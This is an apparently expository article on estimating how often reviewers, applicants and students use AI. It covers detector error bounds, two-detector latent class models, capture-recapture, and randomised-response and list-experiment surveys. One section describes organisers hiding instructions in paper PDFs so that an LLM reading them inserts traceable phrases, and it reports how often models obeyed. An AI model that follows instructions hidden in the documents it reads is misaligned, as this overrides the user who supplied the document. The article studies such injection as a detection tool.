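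Counts of the mixed reviews can't test either condition, because the 20% split, which has an anchor, and the 40% split, which has none, predict the same counts. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, conclude that irreducibility generally can't be tested directly from unlabelled mixtures. Organisers can refute an anchor by generating AI reviews and finding some with low scores, but they can't confirm one, because reviewers may use models and prompts the organisers never tried.

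A watermark can be designed to satisfy the condition. AI companies can make a model choose its words in a pattern that anyone with a secret key can detect. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the share can be determined with some patterns but not others. In one common scheme, the key marks some of the vocabulary as green and the model favours green words. If half the vocabulary is green, about half the words in human text will be too, but the rate in AI text depends on the prompt and is unknown. A text with 55% green words could be 10% AI-written if all the AI's words are green, or 50% if 60% of them are. A standard fitting method that chooses between such possibilities by adding a tiny penalty on large values would report 32% in both cases, however long the text.

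Another watermarking scheme gives each word a score between 0 and 1. In human text the scores are spread evenly, so 1% of them fall below 0.01, while in AI text scores close to zero are very rare. If only 0.7% of a text's scores fall below 0.01, people wrote at most about 70% of it. Lowering the cut-off brings this limit closer to the true human share but leaves fewer words to count. The method works only for models that use the watermark, and changing one word also spoils the scores of several words after it.

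### A floor without a ceiling

Most institutions have one detector whose false positive rate they can measure on old text and whose sensitivity they don't know. The Rogan-Gladen formula then has two unknowns. As with the excess-word bound, setting the unknown rate to 100% gives the smallest share that fits:

π ≥ (apparent share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

The data give no ceiling, because the more cases the detector misses, the larger the true share must be.

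Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) faced this problem in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which studies 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme in the United States. Each applicant wrote at least five essays and signed a statement that, from 2023, ruled out generative AI. GPTZero labelled at least one essay AI-written with high confidence for an average of 0.8% of applicants in the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, then for 21.8% in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025.

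The floor for 2025 is therefore 0.553 / 0.992, or 55.7%, give or take about three percentage points for chance. Any estimate of the true share depends heavily on the false negative rate, which the researchers say they "cannot meaningfully estimate" because nobody knows which applicants used AI.

| Share of AI users whom GPTZero catches | Implied share of applicants who used AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 55.7% |
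| 90% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 69.8% |
| 70% | 79.9% |
| 56.1% | 100% |

Isley and colleagues cite earlier tests in which detectors missed little text written entirely by AI, which favours the upper rows. The detector also has several chances to flag an applicant who submitted several AI-written essays. But these rows cover only essays that AI mainly wrote. If the count includes essays that GPTZero labels "mixed", at any level of confidence, 75.6% of applicants are flagged in 2025 and 4.7% to 6.8% in the early years. The floor for this broader kind of use is about 74%.

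Pangram flagged 45.9% of the same applicants and 0.3% of the early ones, which gives a floor of 45.7%. Both floors can be true, and the higher one is more informative. If the 55.7% floor is correct and the two detectors' labels mean the same thing, Pangram flagged at most about 82% of the AI users.

The floor still assumes that the false positive rate has not risen since 2022. It would have risen if applicants had picked up AI phrasing from their reading. But even a rise from 0.8% to 10% would lower the 2025 floor only to 51%, so it is fairly safe to conclude that at least about half of applicants used AI.

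The missed cases also affect the study's other main result. After the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other characteristics, applicants' admission rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay they submitted. Some of the supposed non-users were probably AI users whom GPTZero missed, so the researchers caution that they may have measured only the effect of detectable AI use.

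Organisers who can defend a minimum sensitivity can also set an upper limit on the share of AI users. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, derived such bounds for COVID-19, assuming that tests caught 70% to 95% of infected people. Under the same assumption, the share of AI users among the 2025 applicants would be between 59% and 80%.

Stoye objects to the alternative of assuming what proportion of negative results are correct, which two other researchers had put at 60% to 90%. Under that assumption, at least a tenth of the people who tested negative would be infected even if every test came back negative, and no data could bring the upper bound on the infection rate below 40%. An organiser who assumes that 90% of unflagged reviews are human is also assuming part of the answer.

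Treating a better detector as the truth is also risky. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) reanalysed a COVID-19 rapid test that appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when compared with laboratory tests. If the laboratory tests themselves missed 10% of infections, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%, because it also missed most of the infections they missed. A cheap detector would likewise look better than it is when compared with an expensive one if both missed the same reviews.

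### Two detectors on two groups of text

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show how to estimate the shares and the error rates together, without any verified cases. They apply two imperfect tests to everyone in two populations. Each person tests positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither. The four counts in each population add up to the number of people tested, so only three are independent, which gives six independent counts in all. There are also six unknowns: the share in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

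The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and the true share to differ between them. The tests must also err independently. Among true cases, a miss by one test must not change the chance of a miss by the other, and the same must hold for false alarms among non-cases.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the tests had false negative rates of 3.4% and 3.1%. These rates were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the sanatorium researchers had measured directly on 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, though the method did not use the culture results.

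Here is an invented example with two detectors and 10,000 reviews from each of two conferences.

| Flagged by | Conference A | Conference B |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 569 | 2,246 |
| Detector 1 only | 681 | 1,254 |
| Detector 2 only | 311 | 674 |
| Neither | 8,439 | 5,826 |

Detector 1 flagged 12.5% of reviews at A and 35% at B. Detector 2 flagged 8.8% and 29.2%. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag 12.5% × 8.8% = 1.10% of the reviews at A. In fact, both flagged 5.69%, an excess of 4.59 points. At B the excess is 12.24 points. The detectors flag the same review more often than chance predicts because they respond to the same AI reviews. If π is the share of AI reviews and J is a detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, the excess equals π(1 − π) × J₁ × J₂.

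Let Δ be the difference between the two true shares. Detector 1's apparent share rises from A to B by J₁ × Δ, which is 22.5 points, and detector 2's by J₂ × Δ, which is 20.4 points. Multiplying these gives J₁ × J₂ × Δ² = 0.0459. Dividing each excess by this number cancels the detectors' accuracy and leaves

π_A(1 − π_A) = 1.00 × Δ²

π_B(1 − π_B) = 2.67 × Δ²

Since Δ is π_B − π_A, there are two equations and two unknowns, and solving them gives shares of 10% at A and 40% at B. Detector 1 then has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and detector 2 has 70% and 2%. Shares of 90% and 60% also solve the equations, but only if the detectors flag human reviews more often than AI ones, which Hui and Walter rule out.

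### When detectors make the same mistakes

Suppose the two detectors tend to miss the same AI reviews, perhaps because some reviewers reworded the output. Each detector is as accurate as before, but together they catch 63% of AI reviews instead of the 56% that independence implies. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) represents this by adding a covariance, here 0.07, to the product of the sensitivities. The equations that assume independence now give shares of 8.8% and 35.2% instead of 10% and 40%, and sensitivities of 90% and 79% instead of 80% and 70%, because AI reviews that both detectors miss look like human ones.

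False alarms shared by both detectors raise the estimates. If both flag 1.05% of human reviews, instead of the 0.1% expected if their false alarms were independent, the estimated shares are 11.6% and 41.1%. The error matters most where AI use is rare. For example, a true share of 1% would be estimated at 2.8%. In all these cases the model fits the counts perfectly because it has as many unknowns as observed quantities, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimates are right.

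Medical statisticians largely agree on the size of this problem. Torrance-Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, reports that the bias is often relatively small but can be more serious when the disease is rare and the tests have low specificity. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) also found that the bias was generally small, and that adding a covariance to the model worked well when the bias was larger.

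With two tests, each added covariance is another unknown that the counts cannot determine, so analysts need outside assumptions. Dendukuri and Joseph discuss two tests for an intestinal worm given to 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada. A stool examination found the worm in 25% of them and a blood test in 77%. Either figure could be the true share, depending on which test an analyst trusts, and the choice of assumptions would matter even with an infinite sample.

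Two AI detectors are probably more alike than the X-ray and blood test that Hui and Walter suggest as an independent pair, because both judge the wording of a text. Organisers can check for shared false alarms by running both detectors on old reviews, but checking for shared misses requires verified AI reviews. Adding a third detector in a single population also gives as many quantities as unknowns, seven of each (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012, *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*), but then all three detectors have to err independently.

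Lewis and Torgerson also warn that the Hui-Walter method can perform very poorly when the two shares are similar. If they are equal, Δ is zero and the second population adds no information. Late and early reviews from one conference might be a good pair, because estimated AI use at past conferences rose sharply just before the deadline while the subject matter stayed the same. The method also needs large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* plans a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test and predicts that 50,000 samples would estimate a sensitivity of 70% only to within about five points.

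The admissions study had two detectors and several years with different shares. Its published tables give each detector's total but not the number of applicants that both detectors flagged, so outsiders can't apply the method to the published data.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of detected cases, provided neither list contains false alarms:

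total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both lists

Suppose a detector with a very strict threshold catches 300 AI reviews, a planted instruction catches 200, and 60 reviews are caught by both. The planted instruction caught 60 of the detector's 300 reviews, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all AI reviews, there are 200 / 0.2, or 1,000, in total, of which the organisers have found 440.

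False alarms inflate the estimated total because they lengthen a list without adding much to the overlap. If the detector's list wrongly includes 100 human-written reviews, the estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,333.

The method fails badly when the same careless users appear on both lists. Suppose 1,000 reviewers used AI, and 200 pasted the output unchanged while 800 reworded it.

| | Careless (200) | Careful (800) | Total |
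|---|---|---|---|
| On the detector's list | 180 | 160 | 340 |
| On the planted instruction's list | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| On both lists | 144 | 8 | 152 |

The formula gives 340 × 200 / 152, or about 447, less than half the true number. Within each group the two methods are independent, but a review on one list probably came from a careless reviewer, so it is likely to be on the other list too. If the careful reviewers never appeared on either list, the formula would count only the careless ones. The estimate can also be too high, because the overlap shrinks if organisers stop searching for planted phrases in reviews that the detector has already flagged.

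*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) gives the general relation behind these calculations. If a known fraction of the true cases carry a label, dividing the labelled share by that fraction gives the total share. Capture-recapture uses each list to estimate that fraction for the other. Many methods in the survey assume that the labelled cases are a random subset of the true ones, but it also covers situations in which true cases that resemble non-cases are less likely to get a label. Reviewers who hide their AI use fit this description reasonably well. This is a reason not to build an AI reference sample from reviews that organisers have caught, since the sample would represent careless reviewers best.

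### Information that makes the share identifiable

The rows below start from a body of new reviews whose authorship nobody has verified.

| Added information | What the organisers can estimate | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A detector's false positive rate | A floor | Human writing has changed since the old reviews |
| The false positive rate and a minimum sensitivity | A floor and a ceiling | The detector catches less than the assumed minimum |
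| The false positive rate and the sensitivity | The share | The AI test texts don't resemble real ones |
| Human reference text and a feature that AI never produces | The share | Some AI text has the feature |
| Human and AI reference text | The share | Reviewers used other models or prompts |
| A watermark key and a continuous score | The share of text with an intact watermark | Reviewers edited the text or used another model |
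| Two detectors and two groups with different shares | The share in each group | The detectors make the same mistakes, or their error rates differ between groups |
| Three detectors and one group | The share | Any two detectors make the same mistakes |
| Two lists of cases without false alarms | The total number of cases | Both lists catch the same careless users |

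## Planting instructions that leave a trace in AI output

Capture-recapture needs lists of AI cases with no false alarms. Planting a hidden instruction that tells an AI to use a chosen phrase can produce such a list. Rao and colleagues developed a statistical test based on this idea, and in 2026 ICML used a version of it to catch reviewers who used LLMs after agreeing not to.

### Why the phrase has to be random

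The organisers draw up a long list of phrases. For each paper, they pick one at random and hide an instruction in the PDF to use that phrase in the review. When a review arrives, they search it for that paper's phrase.

A human reviewer can use phrases from the list by accident. If a human-written review contains three phrases from a list of 1,000, the chance that the random draw picked one of them is 3 in 1,000, because the draw did not depend on what the reviewer wrote. If the organisers do not flag any review that contains more than k phrases from the list, the false positive rate for every human-written review is at most k divided by the length of the list.

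Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase. The first was an opening for the review, assembled from interchangeable words, which had 1,200 versions. The second was a rare technical term from a list of 1,000. The third was an invented citation with a random surname and a year from 2014 to 2024, which had 109,989 versions.

### Limiting the risk of even one false flag

The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to control the family-wise error rate, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. With 10,022 reviews and a total risk of 1%, each review may carry a risk of about one in a million. But a review that contains just one citation from the list has a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching by accident, which is over the limit, so the organisers could never flag anyone.

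Rao and colleagues add up the risks that the reviews actually carry. The 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which all predate ChatGPT, contained an average of 0.032 citations from the list, or about 320 altogether. Each had a 1 in 109,989 chance of being the planted one, so the chance of even one false flag in the whole batch is at most 320 / 109,989, or 0.3%. In general,

family-wise error rate ≤ (list phrases found in all the reviews) / (phrases on the list)

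If the result is too high, the organisers set aside the reviews with the most list phrases, or the phrases that turn up in the most reviews, until the result is low enough. They must do this before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper, because the guarantee fails if the random draw influences what they set aside.

To test the method, the researchers mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing planted phrases into the old ones and accepted a total risk of 1% of wrongly flagging a human review. The method caught all 100 AI reviews when the planted phrase was a citation, six when it was an opening and none when it was a technical term. It flagged no human reviews in any test. Technical terms failed because the list was short and the average human review contained 4.6 of them, so the organisers had to set aside too much.

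### Enforcement at ICML 2026

ICML used a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases and planted instructions in each paper asking for two of them. A review had to contain both phrases to be a match, and there are about 14 billion possible pairs. The chairs published a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of even one false flag. That figure is consistent with every human review happening to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, a number inferred here from the published chance. Eight phrases make 28 pairs, so 53,000 such reviews would contain about 1.5 million pairs, and dividing by 14 billion gives about 1 in 10,000.

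Agarwal and colleagues report that the test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A, which banned LLMs. A person checked each one to make sure the reviewer was not simply commenting on the hidden text. The chairs deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers with flags on more than half of their reviews, and deleted everything those reviewers had written.

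Reviewers who were also authors received the heaviest penalty. ICML requires some authors to review in return for submitting papers, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing under this rule. The chairs rejected all 497 of their papers, about 2% of submissions. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lists breaking the LLM policy as one ground for rejecting everything a reviewer has submitted. Some reviewers later wrote to the chairs to admit the violation, which is further evidence that the flags were right, though the chairs do not say how many.

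### Why 1.5% is a poor estimate of the total

With practically no false positives, the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to the apparent share divided by the sensitivity. The chairs had tested leading LLMs shortly before the submission deadline, and most of them included the phrases over 80% of the time. Dividing 1.5% by 0.8 gives 1.9%, but this corrects for only one of the ways in which the test misses AI use. The full sensitivity is a product of three chances:

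sensitivity = (the reviewer gave the file to an AI system) × (the system obeyed) × (the phrases survived into the submitted review)

The table below keeps the second chance at 80% and tries invented values for the other two.

| File given to an AI system | System obeyed | Phrases survived | Sensitivity | Implied hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 45% | 3.3% |
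| 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 25% | 6% | 25.0% |

All four rows fit the 795 flags, so the test gives no useful upper bound on π. The lower bound is very solid, because chance variation in the 1.5% is only about 0.1 percentage points either way. If π is defined narrowly, as the share of reviews in which somebody gave the paper to an LLM and pasted in the reply, the first and third chances are close to 100% and 1.9% is a fair estimate. But Policy A banned every use of an LLM, and in an anonymous survey 22.5% of the reviewers under it reported using one.

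The survey by Dudík and his co-authors also suggests why the first and third chances might be low. Among all reviewers who used LLMs, 73.8% said they had used one to polish their own text, and 66.5% to understand the paper. Polishing a draft doesn't require the paper's file. A reviewer who asks for an explanation does hand over the file, but the phrases may appear only in the chatbot's answer, not in the review.

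The second probability is easier to measure, but it varies. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, one OpenAI model included the invented citation every time but the technical term only 45% of the time. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) tested a classroom version that hides the request in an assignment's text. Six of the thirteen set-ups never produced the planted phrase. One company's older models included it every time and its newest never did, probably because the company now strips out the hidden characters. A recent model from another company told the user that the message contained hidden instructions.

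The classroom version hides text differently from ICML's, so the rates at which models obeyed it do not apply to peer review. Those rates are also imprecise, because each model had only twelve trials, and a model that obeys 80% of the time has about a 7% chance of obeying in all twelve. The rate can fall from 100% to zero between model versions, so it is useful only if the organisers measure it again during the review period, with the models reviewers are using then.

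There is little evidence on the third chance. When Rao and colleagues had a second LLM reword the reviews, the citation survived in 94% to 100% of cases and the technical term in 81% to 95%, depending on the model. The experiment did not test editing by hand, which a reviewer might do.

Laboratory success rates for other planted signals have the same limitation. Arizona State University's *Outsmarting AI in the classroom* (2026) describes IntegrityShield, a system that makes small changes to exam papers so that AI systems answer in recognisable ways, and reports that it identifies AI-assisted work with about 90% reliability. If the testers gave the altered exams directly to AI systems, the 90% figure doesn't account for the chance that an altered exam reaches an AI in real use.

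The test's sensitivity can also differ between groups. ICML ran the same test, without penalties, on the roughly 34,000 reviews written under Policy B, which let reviewers upload papers to an LLM. It flagged 2.9% of them, about twice the rate under Policy A, but AI use was not necessarily twice as common. Reviewers who may use an LLM openly probably use it differently from those who have promised not to, so the test may catch a different share of the AI use in each group.

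### What random planting could add to an estimate

A conference that wants a total instead of a list of offenders can use a looser rule. Suppose ICML had counted every review that contained at least one of its two phrases. A human-written review that contains eight phrases from the dictionary has about a 16 in 170,000 chance of including one of the two planted phrases. That would produce about five false flags in 53,000 reviews, which is unacceptable for accusations but adds only 0.01 percentage points to the estimated share.

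Counting partial matches would also help measure sensitivity. Suppose 800 reviews contain both phrases and 400 contain exactly one. If each phrase appears independently with probability r in reviews built on an LLM's reply, the ratio of one-phrase to two-phrase reviews is 2(1 − r) / r. Here the ratio is 0.5, so r is 80%. The number of such reviews is 800 / 0.8², or 1,250, of which 50 contain neither phrase. This estimate is too low if an LLM that ignores one request usually ignores the other too, so it would be better to put the two requests in separate places. It also leaves out reviewers who never gave the file to an LLM or never used the LLM's wording.

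The number of flagged reviews per reviewer at ICML provides a second clue. Policy A reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and the 506 flagged reviewers had an average of 1.6 flagged reviews. They may have used an LLM for only one or two reviews, with the test catching nearly all of them, in which case LLMs contributed to close to 1.5% of reviews. But if reviewers who used an LLM did so for all five reviews, and each review had a 23% chance of being caught, flagged reviewers would also average 1.6 flags. About 11% of them would have flags on more than half of their reviews, close to the 10% that ICML found. In that case LLMs contributed to about 6.5% of reviews. Running a detector over the flagged reviewers' other reviews would help decide between these explanations.

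Organisers could also vary the request at random, for example by having half of the papers ask for a citation and half for a technical term. The two halves would go to similar reviewers, so any difference in the number of matches must come from how often LLMs obey and how often the phrase survives. Comparing the matches gives the ratio of the two sensitivities but not the value of either one. Organisers could leave some papers without any instruction as a comparison group. Counting the reviews that a detector flags in each group could then show whether planting changes reviewers' behaviour.

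### Consent, trust and assistive software

ICML's reviewers were better informed than most. Those under Policy A had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and the chairs did not assign that policy to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B. The method was public for almost the whole review period. ICML also required authors' consent for LLM use in reviewing.

NeurIPS has said less, and its organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective. Aiersilan and colleagues argue that teachers should announce the policy anyway and treat a match as the start of a conversation with the student. They accept that students who know what to look for will leave fewer traces. Disclosure therefore makes the method fairer but lowers its minimum estimate of AI use. If a conference changes how much it discloses from one year to the next, it can't compare the two counts.

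Planting instructions in secret can harm people who did nothing wrong. ICML forbids authors to hide instructions to LLMs in their papers, and may reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors did not know. Willison (2025) quotes ICML as treating prompts that seek a good review as misconduct and prompts that detect LLM use as acceptable. A reviewer who finds hidden text cannot always tell which kind it is. Sören Auer, the computer scientist who objected to the NeurIPS prompts, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. NeurIPS says that when reviewers ask, it tells them not to penalise the papers.

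Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed for NeurIPS and in the organisers' version of her own paper. The Transmitter reports that phrases from the conference include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. If NeurIPS used a few fixed phrases instead of drawing them at random for each paper, its false positive rate would depend on how often people write those phrases, and the guarantee described above would not apply.

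The guarantee also assumes that human reviewers never come across the request. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* warns that many disabled readers do. A screen reader, which turns text into speech for blind people, reads white or tiny text aloud like any other. Display settings that change colours and font sizes can make hidden text visible. A reviewer who hears or sees an instruction to include a phrase may reasonably think it comes from the organisers and follow it. The match would then lead to a false accusation that the 1 in 10,000 figure does not cover, and a check for reviewers who merely mention the hidden text might miss the error.

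According to the university, offering a clean copy on request does not fully solve the problem, because people would have to disclose a disability and some need assistive software unexpectedly. Organisers could also ask each flagged reviewer how they read the paper before penalising them.

Shah, who led the ICML effort, says researchers gave it "overwhelming support". Some respondents to the ICML survey also praised it but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. If they are right, the number of flags will fall in later years even if AI use does not.

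## Designing survey questions that protect the respondent

Planted phrases catch only people who paste in what an AI system wrote. A survey can also reach the others, if they answer honestly. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that people misreport a sensitive fact only when they have somebody in mind who might judge the answer, believe this person could find out their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one.

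A reviewer who used an LLM under ICML's ban could easily meet all four conditions. The chairs wanted the answer to be "no", and they rejected the papers of reviewers they caught. The survey was anonymous, but reviewers had to take the organisers' word for that. Admitting use can also be embarrassing. Alex Kale, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who co-wrote a study of students' under-reporting, told The Hechinger Report that students don't want their peers to think they are dishonest or can't do the work.

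Protected questions are meant to reassure respondents that nobody can find out their answers. They don't help when respondents don't want to admit their AI use even to themselves.

### Warner's randomised response

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), gave each respondent a spinner to use out of the interviewer's sight. An online survey of reviewers could use a phone number instead:

1. The reviewer thinks of a friend's phone number and looks at the last digit.
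2. If the digit is between 0 and 6, the reviewer responds to the statement "I used AI". If it is 7, 8 or 9, the reviewer responds to "I did not use AI".
3. The reviewer reports only "yes" or "no" and keeps the digit secret.

Let t be the chance of getting the statement "I used AI", here 0.7, and y the proportion of respondents who say "yes". AI users say "yes" with probability t and everybody else with probability 1 − t, so

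y = tπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)

and therefore

π = (y + t − 1) / (2t − 1)

Suppose 420 of 1,000 reviewers say "yes". If nobody had used AI, about 300 would have said "yes", and if everybody had, about 700 would have. The estimated share who used AI is (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30), or 30%.

The standard error of y is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000), or 1.56 percentage points. Dividing by 0.40 gives a standard error of 3.9 points for π, against 1.4 points for a direct question that everybody answers truthfully. Warner splits the variance into a part from sampling people and a part from the spinner. In this example, the spinner accounts for 86% of the variance.

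This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with sensitivity and specificity both set to 0.7. The organisers choose these rates instead of estimating them from test texts, so the rates add no uncertainty if respondents follow the instructions.

The choice of t trades privacy against precision. These figures assume 1,000 reviewers and a true share of 30%.

| Chance of getting "I used AI" | Chance that a "yes" comes from an AI user | Standard error |
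|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 7.9 points |
| 70% | 50% | 3.9 points |
| 80% | 63% | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 79% | 1.9 points |
| 100% (direct question) | 100% | 1.4 points |

At 50% the answers would carry no information. Any other setting protects respondents only partly. At 70%, for example, a "yes" raises the chance that a particular reviewer used AI from 30% to 50%. That is too weak to prove that the reviewer used AI, but a nervous reviewer may still worry about it.

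### Unrelated questions and forced responses

In Warner's design both statements are about the forbidden act, which may put people off. The unrelated-question design replaces "I did not use AI" with something harmless. With probability t the reviewer answers the AI question, and otherwise a question such as "Was your mother born between January and June?" If a known proportion b of people would say "yes" to the harmless question, then

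π = [y − (1 − t)b] / t

Suppose each respondent has a 70% chance of being asked about AI use (t = 0.7) and otherwise gets a harmless question that half of people would answer "yes" to (b = 0.5). If the true share of AI users is 30%, 36% of answers will be "yes", and the standard error for 1,000 people is 2.2 points. Enough people must be able to answer "yes" to the harmless question that a "yes" doesn't give away AI use. *Two new models for survey sampling with sensitive characteristic* (Yu, Tian and Tang, 2008) describes a version that asks about being born in April. That would cut the standard error to 1.9 points, but only one person in twelve was born in April, so 93% of "yes" answers would come from AI users.

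A forced-response design drops the second question. The reviewer rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1, says "no" on a 6, and answers truthfully on anything else. The proportion of "yes" answers is 1/6 + (2/3)π, so

π = (y − 1/6) / (2/3)

Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, use the randomising device to supply the masking answers, and extend the idea to questions whose answer is a number, such as how many reviews somebody wrote with AI. They argue that the procedure suits computer-assisted surveys. But respondents then have to trust that the software isn't recording the draw, which they wouldn't need to do if they rolled a die themselves.

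In these examples, both designs are more precise than Warner's because they give respondents less privacy. The unrelated question has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%, and the die has 83%. Warner's design with t set to the same value would have exactly the same standard error and reveal exactly as much. The reason to prefer either design is that respondents may find it easier to understand or less unpleasant to answer.

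In a simpler forced-response design, respondents flip a coin, say "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails. If they follow the rules, only those who did not use AI can say "no", so "no" is safe and "yes" is the only suspicious answer. Some people who did not use AI will not want to say "yes" just because they threw heads. If the true share is 30%, 65% of respondents should say "yes". If a tenth of those who throw heads say "no" anyway, the share saying "yes" drops to 60% and the estimate of AI use drops to 20%.

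### The crosswise model

Yu and colleagues removed both the device and the incriminating answer. In their crosswise model the reviewer reads two statements together:

- I used AI to write or edit a review.
- The birthday I have in mind falls on one of the first nine days of a month.

The reviewer then reports whether the answers to the two statements are the same (both true or both false) or different, and neither report is an admission. The birthday should belong to somebody whose date of birth the organisers don't have. *Two New Nonrandomized Response Models for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* gives a similar instruction, in which respondents think of a person and keep the choice to themselves.

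If b is the proportion for whom the harmless statement is true, about 30% here, and y is the proportion who report "the same", then

π = (y + b − 1) / (2b − 1)

When 58% report "the same", π is (0.58 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.60 − 1), or 30%. The formulas for π and its standard error have the same form as Warner's, and the standard error is 3.9 points for 1,000 people. The model's advantage is that it works in a postal or online questionnaire and nobody has to answer the AI question by itself.

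The drawback of the crosswise model is that people can answer without thinking. If a fraction r of respondents pick an answer at random, the analyst will count half of them as AI users, and the estimate becomes (1 − r)π + r/2, where π is the true share. With a tenth answering at random, a true 30% comes out as 32%, which hardly matters, but a true 5% comes out as 9.5%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) reports that researchers think the crosswise model is more prone to random answering than other randomised designs. Atsusaka and Stevenson derive the bias and a correction for it in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*. An organiser can also measure r by adding a question in the same format about something that practically nobody has done, because the estimated share for that question will be about r/2.

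The plain model produces only one proportion, so an analyst can't test whether the model fits the data. The extended version randomly splits people into two groups whose harmless statements are true for complementary proportions, say 30% and 70%. Both groups should give the same estimate of π. If the true π is 30% and a tenth of respondents always tick "the same" without reading, the groups give about 20% and 45%, which reveals the problem. If that tenth answer at random instead, both groups give 32%, so the test doesn't detect the guessing.

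### The list experiment

A list experiment, or item count technique, needs no randomising by the respondent. The organisers divide reviewers at random into two groups and give the control group a list of harmless statements:

- I reviewed for more than one conference this year.
- I read at least one of the papers on paper.
- I wrote most of my reviews at a weekend.
- I reviewed a paper outside my main field.

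The control group gets four statements, and the treatment group gets the same four plus "I used AI to write or edit a review". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them, not which ones. The estimate of π, the share of reviewers who used AI this way, is the treatment group's average count minus the control group's. If 500 reviewers in the control group average 2.0 and 500 in the treatment group average 2.3, the estimate is 30%.

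Suppose each harmless statement is true for half of reviewers and the answers are unrelated. Each then adds 0.25 to the variance of a person's count, or 1.00 in all. The AI statement adds 0.21. The standard error is

√(1.00/500 + 1.21/500) = 6.6 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from 17% to 43%. It is this wide because only half of the respondents see the AI statement, and because the harmless answers add about five times as much variation to each count as the AI answer does. In the earlier experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, the variance of the harmless count averaged 0.75, which would lower the standard error to 5.9 points. A list only slightly noisier than that average raises the standard error above six points.

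Blair and colleagues calculated that with 2,000 people and typical items, a list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision.

Small list experiments therefore give very imprecise estimates. Bazer (2025), in *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students*, registered one for 600 students in the Philippines, with 300 in each group and four harmless items. If the items had average variability and half of the students used AI, the standard error of the estimated share would be nearly eight percentage points. Bazer also plans to compare kinds of student, and the standard error of a difference between two halves of the sample would be about 15 percentage points.

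A double list experiment cuts the variance by about half, which lowers the standard error in the example to 4.7 points. Everyone gets two different lists, and the AI statement appears in one list for half of the people and in the other list for the rest, so each person serves once in the treatment group and once in the control group. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design with 1,996 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and asked another 504 the question directly. Their statement was about ever having used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. They point out that it covers permitted as well as forbidden use, a wording problem that the list design doesn't fix.

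### What a list experiment assumes

The difference in averages equals π only under two assumptions. The "no design effect" assumption is that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how many harmless ones a person counts. The "no liars" assumption is that people in the treatment group include the sensitive statement in their count if it is true of them.

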